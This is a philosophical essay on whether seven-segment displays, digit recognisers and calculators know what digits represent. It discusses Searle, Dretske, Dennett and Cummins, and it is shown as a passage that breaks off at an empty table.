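# Whether a machine that classifies or displays a digit knows or understands what the digit represents

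## The example: a display, a recogniser, a calculator and a reader

A seven-segment display, like those on alarm clocks and pocket calculators, shows the digits 0 to 9 by lighting different combinations of seven bars. A digit recogniser does the reverse, taking in a pattern of lit bars or a photograph of a digit and putting out a label from "0" to "9". Either machine can handle a "5" for years without a mistake. Whether it knows or understands anything about five is a question for the philosophy of mind, and people who answer it differently often mean different things by "know" and "understand".

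Philosophers have mostly debated this question through the examples of pocket calculators, thermostats and the coin testers in vending machines. The seven-segment display is a simpler example of the same kind. Its workings can be described in half a page, so nobody can claim that the understanding is in some part that no one has inspected.

The display consists of the seven bars and the decoder, a small circuit that lights the bars according to a four-bit code. The recogniser takes a pattern of bars, or an image of a digit, and outputs one of ten labels. The calculator takes digits entered by key press, computes with them, and shows the result as digits. The reader is a person who sees the digit and knows what number it stands for.

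That last phrase depends on the distinction between numerals and numbers, which everyday speech blurs. A numeral is a mark that stands for a number. Many numerals, including "5" and the Roman "V", stand for the same number, five.

### How the display works

Engineers letter the six outer bars a to f, clockwise from the top, and the middle bar g. A digit reaches the decoder as four electrical signals, each on (1) or off (0). The four positions stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 0101 means 4 + 1. This scheme is called binary-coded decimal. The decoder turns the four signals into seven, one for each bar, following the table that STEMpedia's *Seven Segment Truth Table Decoded With Real Examples* gives to beginners in electronics. The last column below repeats each pattern with c (bottom right) and d (bottom) struck out, which will matter for the recogniser.

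| Digit | Code | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | a, b, e, f, g only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11110 |
| 1 | 0001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 01000 |
| 2 | 0010 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11101 |
| 3 | 0011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11001 |
| 4 | 0100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01011 |
| 5 | 0101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10011 |
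| 6 | 0110 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10111 |
| 7 | 0111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11000 |
| 8 | 1000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11111 |
| 9 | 1001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11011 |

So the code 0101 lights a, c, d, f and g, and the panel shows a "5".

Each row of the table describes a digit, and each column describes a bar. To build the circuit, the designer has to work from the columns and write a separate rule for each bar, as the online lesson *Designing a Seven-Segment Decoder* explains. Bar c is dark only for "2", so it has a very short rule, which is to light c if the 4-signal is on, the 1-signal is on, or the 2-signal is off. Bar e is on for "0", "2", "6" and "8", and its rule is to light e if the 1-signal is off and either the 4-signal is off or the 2-signal is on. The seven rules share only their four inputs and some of their parts. Fully simplified, they contain twenty-five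 terms, of which only fifteen are different, and a real chip includes each of the fifteen once.

Exactly one of those fifteen terms, "4-signal on, 2-signal off, 1-signal on", comes on for only one digit, which is 5. Someone who searched the circuit for the part that deals with five would find this term, but it only helps to run the bottom bar.

Four signals have sixteen combinations and there are only ten digits, so six codes are left over. A lab sheet from Denison University lists these codes, 1010 to 1111, as invalid. The designer decides what the panel shows for them. One Texas Instruments chip blanks the display for every code above 1001, while another of the company's chip families lights special symbols so that an engineer can see which code arrived. Neither choice is an error, because these codes don't represent digits.

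### How little a recogniser needs

Seven bars that can each be on or off make 2⁷ = 128 patterns, and ten of those are digits. The simplest recogniser has a wire from each bar and a fixed table that turns the pattern into a label, though fewer than seven wires can be enough.

The last column of the table shows why. With c and d gone, the ten digits still have ten different patterns, so bars a, b, e, f and g are enough to tell them all apart. None of the five can go as well. "8" and "9" differ only in e, "8" and "6" only in b, "8" and "0" only in g, "3" and "9" only in f, and "1" and "7" only in a. Cut any one of these wires and at least two digits become the same digit as far as the machine is concerned. (Four on-off signals have sixteen combinations, so four bars could in principle have done for ten digits. The shapes people happen to use rule it out.)

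This holds for the style in which "6" has a top bar and "9" has a bottom bar. Texas Instruments also sells decoders that leave these tails off. Without the tails, the same five bars still suffice, but b is no longer special, since a machine with a wire from d instead would work equally well.

A recogniser can therefore classify every digit correctly with no connection to two of the seven bars. To identify "5", it needs only bars b and e. Only "5" and "6" leave b dark, and of those two only "6" has e lit. A recogniser that tests b first and e second can output "5" because both are dark, without any signal from the five bars that make up the figure. The same recogniser will also output "5" for an unplugged panel, even though it classifies every actual digit correctly.

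Real bars stick and burn out, and which bars matter for recognising a "5" depends on how reliable they are. In *LED display domain* (Breiman, Friedman and colleagues, 1988), a standard practice problem for programs that learn from examples, each of the seven bars has a 10% chance of showing the opposite of what it should. All seven are correct a little under half the time, but the best possible classifier still gets 74% of the digits right, because it picks the true digit in about half of the cases where at least one bar is wrong. The early learning programs that Breiman and colleagues list scored between 71% and 73.3%, close to that limit. Under this noise, c and d are no longer redundant. A machine with only the other five bars could get at most about 70% of the digits right, calculated from the 32 possible patterns of those bars, so c and d add roughly four correct digits in every hundred.

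The problem description calls the ten digits "concepts". In machine learning, a concept is normally a class that a program has to learn to pick out. Philosophers require much more of a concept, and it is easy to move from the first sense to the second without noticing.

Recognising a digit in a photograph is harder than recognising one from seven bars, because a handwritten "5" can vary in many ways and the input is thousands of pixels. But a recogniser that works from photographs still takes in a pattern and outputs one of ten labels.

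### What the calculator adds

Between its keys and its display, the calculator stores and combines digit codes, which neither the display nor the recogniser does. Pressing "4", "3" and "2" stores the codes 0100, 0011 and 0010 next to one another. The calculator adds numbers by combining their codes, but the Denison lab sheet warns that ordinary binary addition on these codes need not give the correct code for the sum. For example, adding 5 and 7 in binary (0101 + 0111) gives 1100, which is one of the six codes that stand for no digit. The usual remedy is to add six (0110), which skips over the unused codes. The result is 1 0010, a carried 1 followed by the code for 2, and the panel shows "12".

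Inside the calculator, the code 0101 is used in sums. Adding it to the code for 7 produces the codes for 1 and 2, the digits of 12, and adding it to the code for 3 produces the code for 8. In a bare display, 0101 only lights five bars. People dispute how much this difference matters. The calculator's adding circuit is also separate from its display, so if someone crosses the wires to the panel, the additions continue as before but the wrong figures appear.

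The reader can do much more with the same "12". He can count out twelve eggs, say that twelve is a dozen, split it into two sixes, and suspect that he hit the wrong key if he meant to add 5 and 6. He can also make mistakes about it that have nothing to do with arithmetic.

### What the shape leaves open

In *Up is Down*, Wellons describes riding a lift down from the seventh floor. From where he stood, he could not see the top right bar of the floor display, labelled b. Without b, a "6" looks the same as an "8", and a "5" looks the same as a "9". He read the figures after "7" as "8" and "9", and wondered why the lift was going up when its arrow pointed down. The mistake became obvious at the fourth floor, because a "4" without b does not look like any higher digit.

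The display lit every bar it should have. The part Wellons could see fitted two digits, and he filled in the missing bar wrongly. He corrected himself only at the next floor, using the arrow and his knowledge that lifts pass the floors in order. A five-wire recogniser with its b wire cut would keep confusing the same pairs of digits at every floor, because it has no arrow and no fourth floor to compare with.

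A reader who can see all seven bars can still misread the number. A "6" upside down is a "9", and "12" upside down is "21". cs4fn's *Turning the world upside down* describes an early insulin pen, used by people with diabetes to inject themselves, whose number display didn't show which way up it was. Right-handed users saw the correct dose, but left-handed users held the pen the other way round and saw a different one. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, whose work cs4fn reports, thinks seven-segment displays are fine for some purposes but terrible where safety depends on them.

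In these cases there is at least a right answer about which digit the panel is showing. In others, the shape alone does not determine whether the mark is a digit or a letter. Bars a, c, d, f and g make both a "5" and an "S", and some media players use the same seven bars to spell short words. Even when the marks are certainly digits, the number they represent can be unclear. The numeral "10" stands for ten in decimal, eight in base 8 and two in base 2. The philosopher Steven Horst's *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* (1996) gives the longer example of the string 1101, which is thirteen in base 2 and thirty-seven in base 3. One can add that it is one thousand one hundred and one in decimal, and that it is not a digit for the decoder of a seven-segment display.

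Horst clarifies such cases with a story about an eye test. Jones looks at a chart and says he sees the letter P. He has identified the letter correctly, and he could have done so without knowing any word that contains it. He then goes to another optometrist, who also treats Greek patients, and again reports a P. The optometrist tells him that it is a rho, the Greek letter for the r sound, which has the same shape. Jones insists that he knows a P when he sees one, but the optometrist replies that he drew the chart himself and meant a rho.

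Horst thinks that each has a point. The mark is *interpretable* as a P by English writing conventions and as a rho by Greek ones. The optometrist *intended* a rho. Jones *took it* for a P. These are separate facts, and "it is a P" can express any of them. Similarly, the panel with a, c, d, f and g lit is interpretable as a "5" and as an "S", the maker of the device intended one of them, and a given onlooker takes it for one of them. All three facts involve people and their habits of writing as well as light bars.

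Horst also calls a mark a marker when it is considered as a conventional type, a signifier when it has a meaning, and a counter when it has a role in a rule-governed system. The letters on an eye chart are only markers. A digit in a sum is all three, which is partly why it is hard to say what someone knows by recognising it.

### Three things to know about a "5"

A person who sees a "5" can know which shape it is, that it is a numeral, and which number it stands for, and can know some of these things without the rest. Someone who has never met Arabic numerals could match the "5" on a clock to the "5" on a playing card, but would know only its shape. A tourist looking at a price tag in an unfamiliar script may be sure from the marks' position that they are numerals, but not know which numbers they stand for. An ancient Roman knew the number five but would not have recognised "5" as a name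 for it.

When people say that a recogniser "knows it's a five", they may mean any of these claims. Its behaviour best supports the claim about shape, though even that needs care, given the machine that works from two dark bars. Its behaviour gives no evidence either way on the claim about number, because the label it puts out is just another mark. The label might be the code 0101, which a decoder could turn back into a lit "5" on another panel for a reader to look at.

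Arguments about such machines rely mainly on five words, all vague enough to need a working definition.

A *representation* is a state that stands for something and can therefore be correct or mistaken. If bar b burns out, the code 1000 produces a "6" instead of an "8", and people will say the display is wrong. The display can be wrong only if its pattern stands for something, at least for the people who use it.

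*Intentionality* is the property of being about something. The word has no special connection to intending. A belief about Paris and a wish for rain both have intentionality. A puddle is not about the rain that made it, at least not in the way a weather report is about rain.

A *concept* is a reusable component of thought that can be combined with others and used in inference. Somebody who has the concept of five can think of five apples, five o'clock and fewer than five, and can conclude that if there are five chairs and six guests, one guest will have to stand. The "concepts" in the practice problem above don't require any of these abilities.

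*Knowledge* is getting something right on an adequate basis and not by luck. Most philosophers add that the knower must believe it, which makes the word awkward to apply to a circuit. Others require only a reliable link between the facts and the response, and by that standard a recogniser is a fairly good candidate.

On most accounts, *understanding* means grasping how things are connected well enough to explain, infer and handle new cases. Accounts differ on what else it requires, and some include consciousness.

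With the terms set out this way, a fair part of the disagreement seems to come from people using the same words in different senses. One person says that a pocket calculator knows that 5 + 7 = 12, meaning that it reliably produces the right figures. Another denies it, meaning that the calculator has no beliefs and no idea what twelve is. Both can be right. Horst opens his book with David Hume's remark that when a controversy has gone on for a long time without a result, the parties are probably attaching different ideas to the same terms.

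Hume's suspicion does not settle every question, though, because two people can agree on every 1 and 0 in the table and on the definition of a representation, and still disagree about whether the "5" on the panel would stand for anything if no one were there to read it.

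## Whether a displayed figure means anything to the machine that shows it

A lit "5" would still be five glowing bars in a certain arrangement if nobody were there to read it. People who think it would then stand for nothing usually hold the more general view that a machine's figures have meaning only for the people who build and use the machine.

A mark doesn't get a meaning from its shape alone. The philosopher Hilary Putnam opens *Brains in a vat*, a chapter of his *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), with an ant crawling over sand, whose track happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam expects most people to agree that the ant has not drawn Churchill, since it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict him. If the track had looked like a "5", the ant would not have written a numeral either.

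The display has a better claim to meaning than the ant's track, because an engineer decided which bars each code should light so that people could read the result. A burnt-out bar can therefore make the display wrong, whereas the ant's track could not have been wrong whatever its shape. But the standard of correctness came from the engineer and the public, and philosophers disagree about whether the display then has any meaning of its own.

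Philosophers usually argue about this in terms of derived and original intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something. An encyclopedia is about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it for other people to read, so its intentionality is *derived* from its makers or users. Something has *original* intentionality if what it is about doesn't depend on makers or users in this way. The standard candidate is a thought. When someone thinks of Paris, the thought seems to be about Paris whether or not anyone interprets it.

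Automating the encyclopedia doesn't obviously give it meaning of its own. Suppose a computer holds all the articles and answers typed questions about them. The machine would still be a tool with no interest of its own in Paris, even if a naive user thought a person was answering. By the same reasoning, the "5" on the panel has only derived meaning, and means nothing to the display. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejects this line of thought, calls it a persuasive theme rather than an argument. John Searle gave an argument for it.

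### A person behind the wall

By the time Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Roger Schank's group at Yale had built programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A reader who is asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer no, although this isn't in the story, and programs like Schank's could do the same. Enthusiasts held that such a program literally understood the story.

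Searle imagines doing the program's job himself. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which Chinese shapes to hand back when he receives certain others. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a story and questions, and what he hands back answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good, even though he understands only the English.

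Searle restated the argument several times over the next thirty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes two of the later versions, from which one can set out the steps:

1. A computer running a program works on symbols by their form alone. What it does depends on which shape or signal arrives, whatever that shape or signal stands for.
2. A mind has contents. Someone who understands the story knows that the word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers.
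3. Working on symbols by their form is not enough to give anyone such contents.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding.

The room is meant to support step 3. The man has the whole program but learns no Chinese from it, and a computer running the program has, simply as a computer, nothing that he lacks. The words "by itself" also matter, because Searle denies only that the right program would be enough for thinking. He believes that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and he leaves open whether some other material could do what brains do.

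One can build the same room for the display. An operator behind a wall has four lamps, seven numbered switches and a card with ten lines. When the second and fourth lamps come on, she finds the line for 0101 and closes switches 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. On the other side of the wall, bars a, c, d, f and g light up, and people waiting for a lift see that it has reached the fifth floor. Nobody has told her about the lift, the floors or the bars. She does exactly what the decoder does and doesn't know that she has shown anyone a five.

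People have had jobs rather like hers. Alan Turing wrote English instructions for wartime codebreaking clerks, who did not need to know what the instructions were for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The operator's case supports step 3 about as well as Searle's does, since she can do everything the decoder does while knowing nothing about the figure on the panel. But she can read numerals and knows what five is, so if she walks round to the front of the wall, she will see what she has been doing. She lacked only a connection between a line on her card and that knowledge. The man in the Chinese room, by contrast, could watch people collect his Chinese answers all day and still not understand them. The decoder, unlike the operator, has no knowledge of five for the pattern to connect with.

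Searle applies his conclusion to calculating machines. A computer given "2 plus 2 equals?" will print "4", but in his view it has no idea that "4" means 4. He means that the symbols have no interpretation at all for the computer. He is not objecting that it lacks a theory of its own symbols, since a child who counts four apples lacks one too.

In Searle's view, people say that an adding machine "knows how" to add but not to divide because tools are extensions of human purposes, and people naturally extend their own intentionality to them. He considers this harmless as long as nobody treats the figure of speech as evidence that the machine understands. He also denies that the machine understands even a little. He understands French less well than English and German less well than French, but he doesn't place the machine further down that scale, because he thinks it understands nothing.

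### The systems reply

The best-known objection, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes this as the charge that the thought experiment draws attention to the wrong agent.

Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and symbols, leave the room, and do every step in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. The operator could memorise her ten lines in an evening. She could then work out in her head which switches go with any code, but she would know no more about lifts than before.

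A defender can fall back on the claim that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it produces the right outputs, and whether that is enough is the question in dispute. He adds that a stomach can also be described as taking in, processing and putting out information, yet nobody thinks it understands anything. He responds to the case of a robot with cameras and limbs in the same way, by imagining himself inside it, shuffling the symbols.

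The memorising step is less decisive than Searle suggests. It assumes that if there were any understanding of Chinese in the man's head, the man would have it. The philosopher Ned Block denies this. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course notes on these replies, Block thinks the man is a system that understands English and runs, without being aware of it, another system that understands Chinese. In a related example, David Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious. None of them understands English, and they would find it implausible that together they produce someone who does, even though Cole does understand it.

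Such examples show that Searle's inference can fail, but they do not show that anything in the room understands Chinese. That claim needs a positive reason, and the one offered is the quality of the conversation, which is at least impressive. With the display, the operator, card, switches and bars together produce only ten patterns, and hardly anyone would say that the whole arrangement understands the number five.

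The display is an uncontroversial example of Searle's conclusion but poor evidence for it. It may fail to understand because it processes symbols by their form alone, as Searle thinks, or simply because it does so little. A systems theorist can therefore agree with him about the display and still disagree about a program that converses.

### Whether the meaning does any work

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, also denied that the computers of the time could think, but for a different reason. In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), he asked what the meaning of a machine's symbols contributes to what the machine does. His main example is a police dog. Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989) quotes the example at length before criticising it.

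Dretske describes a dog that has learned to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in a suitcase. A state of its brain occurs when marijuana is near, and in that sense means that marijuana is near. This state makes the tail wag, but Dretske holds that its meaning does not explain why the tail wags. When he himself smells marijuana and wags a finger to signal it, he says, the finger moves because his brain state means that marijuana is present. In his view, machines are like the dog, in that the meaning of their internal states does not explain what they do.

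The display seems to fit this description well. Engineers take the code 0101 to stand for five, but its voltages and the wiring determine which bars light. If they had given 0101 another meaning and left the wiring alone, the same five bars would have lit. But the person in the lift gets out because the "5" means the fifth floor.

Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, goes further and denies that computers do arithmetic. He distinguishes what people do with an instrument from what the instrument does. When a person signs a contract with a pen, the pen only leaves ink. Similarly, when a person adds with a calculator, the calculator only moves electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers. Dretske argues that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever manipulates them. A wrong total can lose a shopkeeper money but has no consequences for the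 calculator.

*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* offers a less flattering explanation of such views. People may fear that if a machine can even add, then, in Dretske's phrase, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached". It is also ironic that many writers now deny machines a mind because machines lack emotion and sense perception, when calculation was one of the higher abilities that traditionally set people above animals. These are fair points about motives, but they don't settle whether a sum means anything to a calculator.

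Beckermann objects to the argument itself, because he finds that "the meaning caused the behaviour", taken literally, isn't true of people. If the meaning *there is a fire* could by itself make someone shout "Fire!", that person would shout at every sign with this meaning, including a sentence in any language. People have to learn what a sign means first, so their behaviour is affected by the meaning they associate with the sign, not by the mere fact that the sign has that meaning. *It Is What You Think* quotes a 1990 remark by Dretske that most materialists expect meaning to turn out to be irrelevant to explaining behaviour. Dretske resisted that expectation, but if it is right, people fail his test along with machines.

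Dretske answered with the example of a doorbell. Someone who has learned that a ring goes with a visitor at the door responds differently to it afterwards. The correlation between ring and visitor gives the ring its meaning, so the meaning has made a difference to the response. Beckermann replies with the example of a dog, Hasso, who has learned that a bell means food in the kitchen. By Dretske's reasoning, Hasso responds to meaning as well, though Dretske had placed dogs among the things that do not. And if Hasso's owner decides to ring the bell only when it rains, the bell's meaning changes but Hasso still runs to the kitchen.

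These objections make it hard to draw the line between people and dogs where Dretske drew it, but they give no reason to think that the figure means anything to the display. Hasso's experience with the bell changed how he responds to it, whereas no experience of fives or fifth floors ever changed the decoder. The engineer knew what 0101 would stand for and wired the circuit accordingly. The case of a recogniser that learned from labelled photographs is less clear, because the examples did change its responses. But the examples paired shapes with labels, so whatever meaning its states acquired concerns shapes and labels more than numbers.

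Dretske and Searle differ most clearly over what a machine would need for a figure to mean anything to it. Searle thinks it would need the causal powers of a brain, and he later tied his conclusion to consciousness as well. Dretske thinks it would need the right history, and in a letter to Dennett he allowed that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though not have it at the moment of its creation. According to the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi notes, he accepts the Chinese Room as a fair challenge but does not think original intentionality is rare or special. He thinks that a compass from a hardware store has it.

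If meaning is what a thing reliably indicates, a compass needle has meaning, because its position depends on where magnetic north is, whether or not anyone looks. The panel also has some meaning of this kind that doesn't come from its users. Its lit bars indicate which code reached the decoder, even if nobody reads them. But this is a fact about electrical signals, not about the number five. It also leaves no room for error, because if bar b has burned out, a lit "6" indicates only that the code for 6 or the code for 8 arrived, which is true. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, quotes Dretske's view that only a system that can get things wrong has "something approximating meaning". The display can be wrong about a number only by its users' standard.

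### Dennett's coin tester

In 1985, during a discussion of error with Jerry Fodor and other philosophers, Dennett proposed starting with a simple case, a vending machine's coin tester accepting a slug (a worthless metal disc). Fodor immediately replied that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett, who had thought Fodor was his ally on this point, made the coin tester the central example in an argument against Fodor and Searle.

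The tester belongs to a soft-drink machine built in the United States. Inserting a quarter puts the tester into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. One can say that Q "means" that a genuine US quarter is here now. The tester also makes "mistakes", since some slugs put it into Q and some good quarters don't. But nothing in the mechanism marks these events as mistakes. Certain slugs put the tester into Q by physical law, just as quarters do, and one could equally describe the device as a quarter-or-slug detector that responded correctly to both. It counts as a quarter detector only because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

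Suppose someone now ships the tester to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have their own design and lettering, but American mints struck them from the same stock as US quarters. Standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart, so the tester accepts quarter-balboas as readily as it accepted quarters. In the US that would have been a mistake, but in Panama the quarter-balboa is the right coin and a US quarter is a kind of slug. What counts as a mistake has changed, although nothing inside the tester has.

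For Dennett, who follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan, what the state means the first time a balboa drops in depends on how the tester came to be used in Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it for its ability to detect balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If it went to Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though somebody may soon notice how useful it is and start using it to detect balboas. Even if the tester arrived with a counter reading 1,435,792 after ten years of American service, the franchise holder's choice would still determine what the state means.

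A digit display can be moved in a similar way. In London, a panel with every bar lit except g shows a zero. In Cairo, people also use numerals in which a small ring means five, so the same figure could be a five there. The circuit is the same in both cities, but whether the panel shows the correct number of free spaces in a car park depends on which numerals the owner has adopted.

Fodor and Searle could agree with all of this so far, since they too think that the meaning of an artefact's states depends on people. They disagree with Dennett when he says the same about human beings. Suppose a man thinks he sees a horse. Someone then moves him to a planet that has no horses but has schmorses, which only a trained biologist could tell from horses, and he sees one. Is he wrongly thinking that it is a horse, or rightly thinking that it is a schmorse? Believers in original intentionality hold that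 there is a fact about which of these he is thinking, or whether he is thinking neither, even if it is hard to find out. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact beyond the man's history, surroundings and behaviour.

Dennett lists Fodor, Searle, Dretske, Tyler Burge, Saul Kripke, Roderick Chisholm, Thomas Nagel, Karl Popper and John Eccles as believers in original intentionality. He lists Millikan, Paul and Patricia Churchland, Donald Davidson, John Haugeland, Richard Rorty, Robert Stalnaker and almost everybody in artificial intelligence on his own side, with W. V. Quine and Wilfrid Sellars as predecessors. These are one participant's lists from the 1980s, and he admits that he deliberately oversimplified the division in an earlier draft. He also counts Putnam as a believer in definite meanings, so a person can agree with Putnam that the ant drew nothing without accepting Dennett's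 view of people.

People find it hard to doubt that their own thoughts have definite meanings. Kripke, writing partly on behalf of an imagined speaker, finds it bizarre to suppose that he lacks direct access to whether he means "plus". Dennett tries to weaken this feeling with a science-fiction story. Someone who wants to see the year 2401 goes into hibernation and leaves a robot in charge of the capsule. For four hundred years the robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and bargain with other robots, and it may take up projects that its owner would have hated. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot's planning is merely *as if* planning. But the biologist Richard Dawkins has described human beings as survival machines, which evolution shaped to preserve their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's meanings are derived because it exists to protect someone else,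 human meanings are derived for the same reason.

### Whether the designer's purpose explains the meaning

The engineer's purpose explains why a "6" for the code 1000 is a fault, and why the circuit lights bar d for 0101. To that extent, Dretske's view that a borrowed meaning is irrelevant to what a machine does needs qualifying. The meaning of 0101 has no effect on the circuit when the signals arrive, but it guided the engineer who decided how the circuit would respond to them.

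But the coin tester shows that the designer's intentions don't always determine what a device's output means. Its designers built it for quarters, but that no longer matters in Panama, because its users there have chosen it for something else. Sometimes users disagree with the maker or with one another, as happened with the insulin pen that left-handed patients held the other way round. Nothing about the pen determines what its figures meant, apart from what the makers intended and what each patient took them to mean.

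The trip to Panama changed the meaning of the tester's state without changing the tester. The tester probably doesn't grasp that meaning, but the change doesn't establish this, because the same reasoning would imply that people don't grasp their own thoughts. Burge maintains that the content of people's thoughts also depends partly on the world around them, so two people could be alike on the inside and think different things. If he is right, a change of meaning without any inner change is not peculiar to machines, and it can't be what deprives the display of understanding. The display and its reader must differ in some other way, perhaps in how much more the reader can do with a five.

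### Whether all meaning can be borrowed

If the display gets its meaning from its readers, the readers must have got theirs from somewhere. The chain of sources could go on for ever, run in a circle, or stop at something that has meaning without getting it from elsewhere. An endless or circular chain wouldn't explain how any meaning got into it.

Dretske makes the same point in a passage reproduced in the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi notes. He remarks that a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient, or at least that such a recipe won't explain what candy is. Similarly, an account of how thoughts get their meaning can't include people who interpret them, because interpreting is already a kind of thinking. It would therefore be circular to say that the "5" has meaning because people interpret it, and that those people's thoughts have meaning because other people interpret them.

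Searle avoids the regress by ending the chain at the brain, but this doesn't explain how a brain comes to mean anything. He regards that as a question for biology, like how plants photosynthesize.

Dennett ends the chain of borrowed meaning at natural selection. He knows this looks odd, because genes and selection have no thoughts, and it is hard to see how real meaning could come from a process that has purposes only in a manner of speaking. He answers that selection can favour a design for one reason and not for another without representing the reason. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because their rhythm was pleasant. If this is enough to give a heart a function, something similar might give a brain state one, and the chain can end in a process that has no meaning of its own.

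This answers the regress, but it makes the word "derived" questionable. The encyclopedia is about things because its authors had thoughts about them. Selection has no thoughts, so a brain state that gets its meaning from selection does not get it from anything that was itself about something. By the usual definition, that makes its meaning original. Dennett and his opponents are therefore partly disagreeing about which word to use for a history that both sides could accept.

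Philosophers still disagree about whether meanings are definite. The tester's state could mean "a quarter," "a quarter or a balboa," or "anything of a certain size and weight." We can ask the franchise holder which is intended, but there is no one to ask what a brain state shaped by natural selection is for. When the evidence supports two answers equally well, Dennett concludes that neither is true. Dretske and Fodor each tried to build a theory that picks out a single answer for thoughts. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because such a theory has to rule out meanings joined by "or."

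The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University told its author that the whole effort to explain mental meaning in scientific terms had failed and that nobody had ever properly solved the disjunction problem. He had always thought that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress, and the three philosophers treated him as hopelessly naive.

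## Whether what the machine does with a figure fixes what it means

Dennett and his opponents agree that a machine's figures get their meaning from the people who make and use the machine. Another view is that a figure gets at least some of its meaning from what the machine does with it. On this view, the calculator should contribute more to the meaning of its figures than the bare display does, because the calculator adds them.

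In *Interpretational Semantics*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1989) develops this view for adding machines. He first asks how a machine can add when addition relates numbers and the machine contains only key presses, voltages and lit bars. He answers that numerals can be states of a machine even if numbers can't, and that the machine adds by handling numerals.

Cummins distinguishes two functions. One, which he calls g, takes a sequence of key presses (clear, first number, plus, second number, equals) to the figure that then appears. Anyone can find out what g is by pressing keys and watching the panel. The other is addition itself, which takes two numbers to their sum. The machine adds if there is an interpretation, I, that assigns numbers to the key presses and the figures in such a way that

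g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

Pressing the keys x displays the figure y exactly when the number assigned to y is the sum of the numbers assigned to x. Cummins compares this to London's Tower Bridge. The lower span is g, the machine's mapping from key presses to figures, the upper span is addition, and the towers are the interpretation that assigns numbers to keys and figures.

Cummins holds that the figures in an adding machine represent numbers because the machine adds, and that nothing more is needed. He thinks this is more important than the reverse explanation, that the machine adds because its figures stand for numbers.

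### Crossed wires

Cummins accepts that "5" would mean five to us whatever the machine did. But if the keys had the wrong labels and someone had crossed the wires to the display, the figure might mean something else in the machine.

Such a case is easy to build with a seven-segment panel. Swapping the wires of the two upper side bars, b and f, and those of the two lower ones, c and e, turns each figure into its mirror image. "0" and "8" look the same, "3" becomes a capital E, and "2" and "5" change places, so a calculator with this panel shows "5" for 1 + 1.

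By the usual convention, the calculator's display is wrong when it shows "5" for 6 − 4 and 9 − 7. But an archaeologist who dug up the calculator without knowing our digits would conclude that this "5" stands for two. Cummins thinks that even calling the wires "crossed" supports his view, because a display is scrambled only if the conventional meanings of its figures differ from their meanings in the machine.

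That last step is weaker than he suggests. The maker could call the display scrambled simply because it doesn't show what he wanted, without supposing that the figures mean anything in the machine. Cummins gives a better reason not to rely on the maker, which is that makers can fail. A programmer may label an item in a bridge-playing program "K-clubs" and intend it to represent the king of clubs. If the program is a hopeless muddle, Cummins says, the item means the king of clubs to the programmer but doesn't represent it in the program.

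The bare display does badly by this standard, since it does no arithmetic. Its gates follow rules that relate signals to the seven bars, not to numbers. An interpretation only has to give each figure the same number as its code. If 0101 and the lit "5" both stood for eight, and the remaining numbers were assigned to the other nine pairs in any order, the display would work exactly as it does now. All 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible assignments fit equally well, so what the display does with a "5" is no evidence of which of the ten numbers it stands for. The same is true of the recogniser, which pairs figures with labels.

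### Four readings of a one-digit adder

Addition rules out nearly all of those 3,628,800 readings. A calculator with room for only one digit would add two digits and drop any carry, so 7 + 5 would show "2". Mathematicians call this addition modulo 10, and it wraps round at ten as a clock does at twelve.

Each figure could instead stand for the last digit of three times its usual number. "2" would then stand for six, "4" for two (from twelve) and "6" for eight (from eighteen). If the panel showed 2 + 4 = 6, this would mean that six plus two is eight, which is also correct. Every other sum would still be correct, because tripling two numbers and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then tripling the sum. Multiplying by seven or nine also works.

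| Figure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
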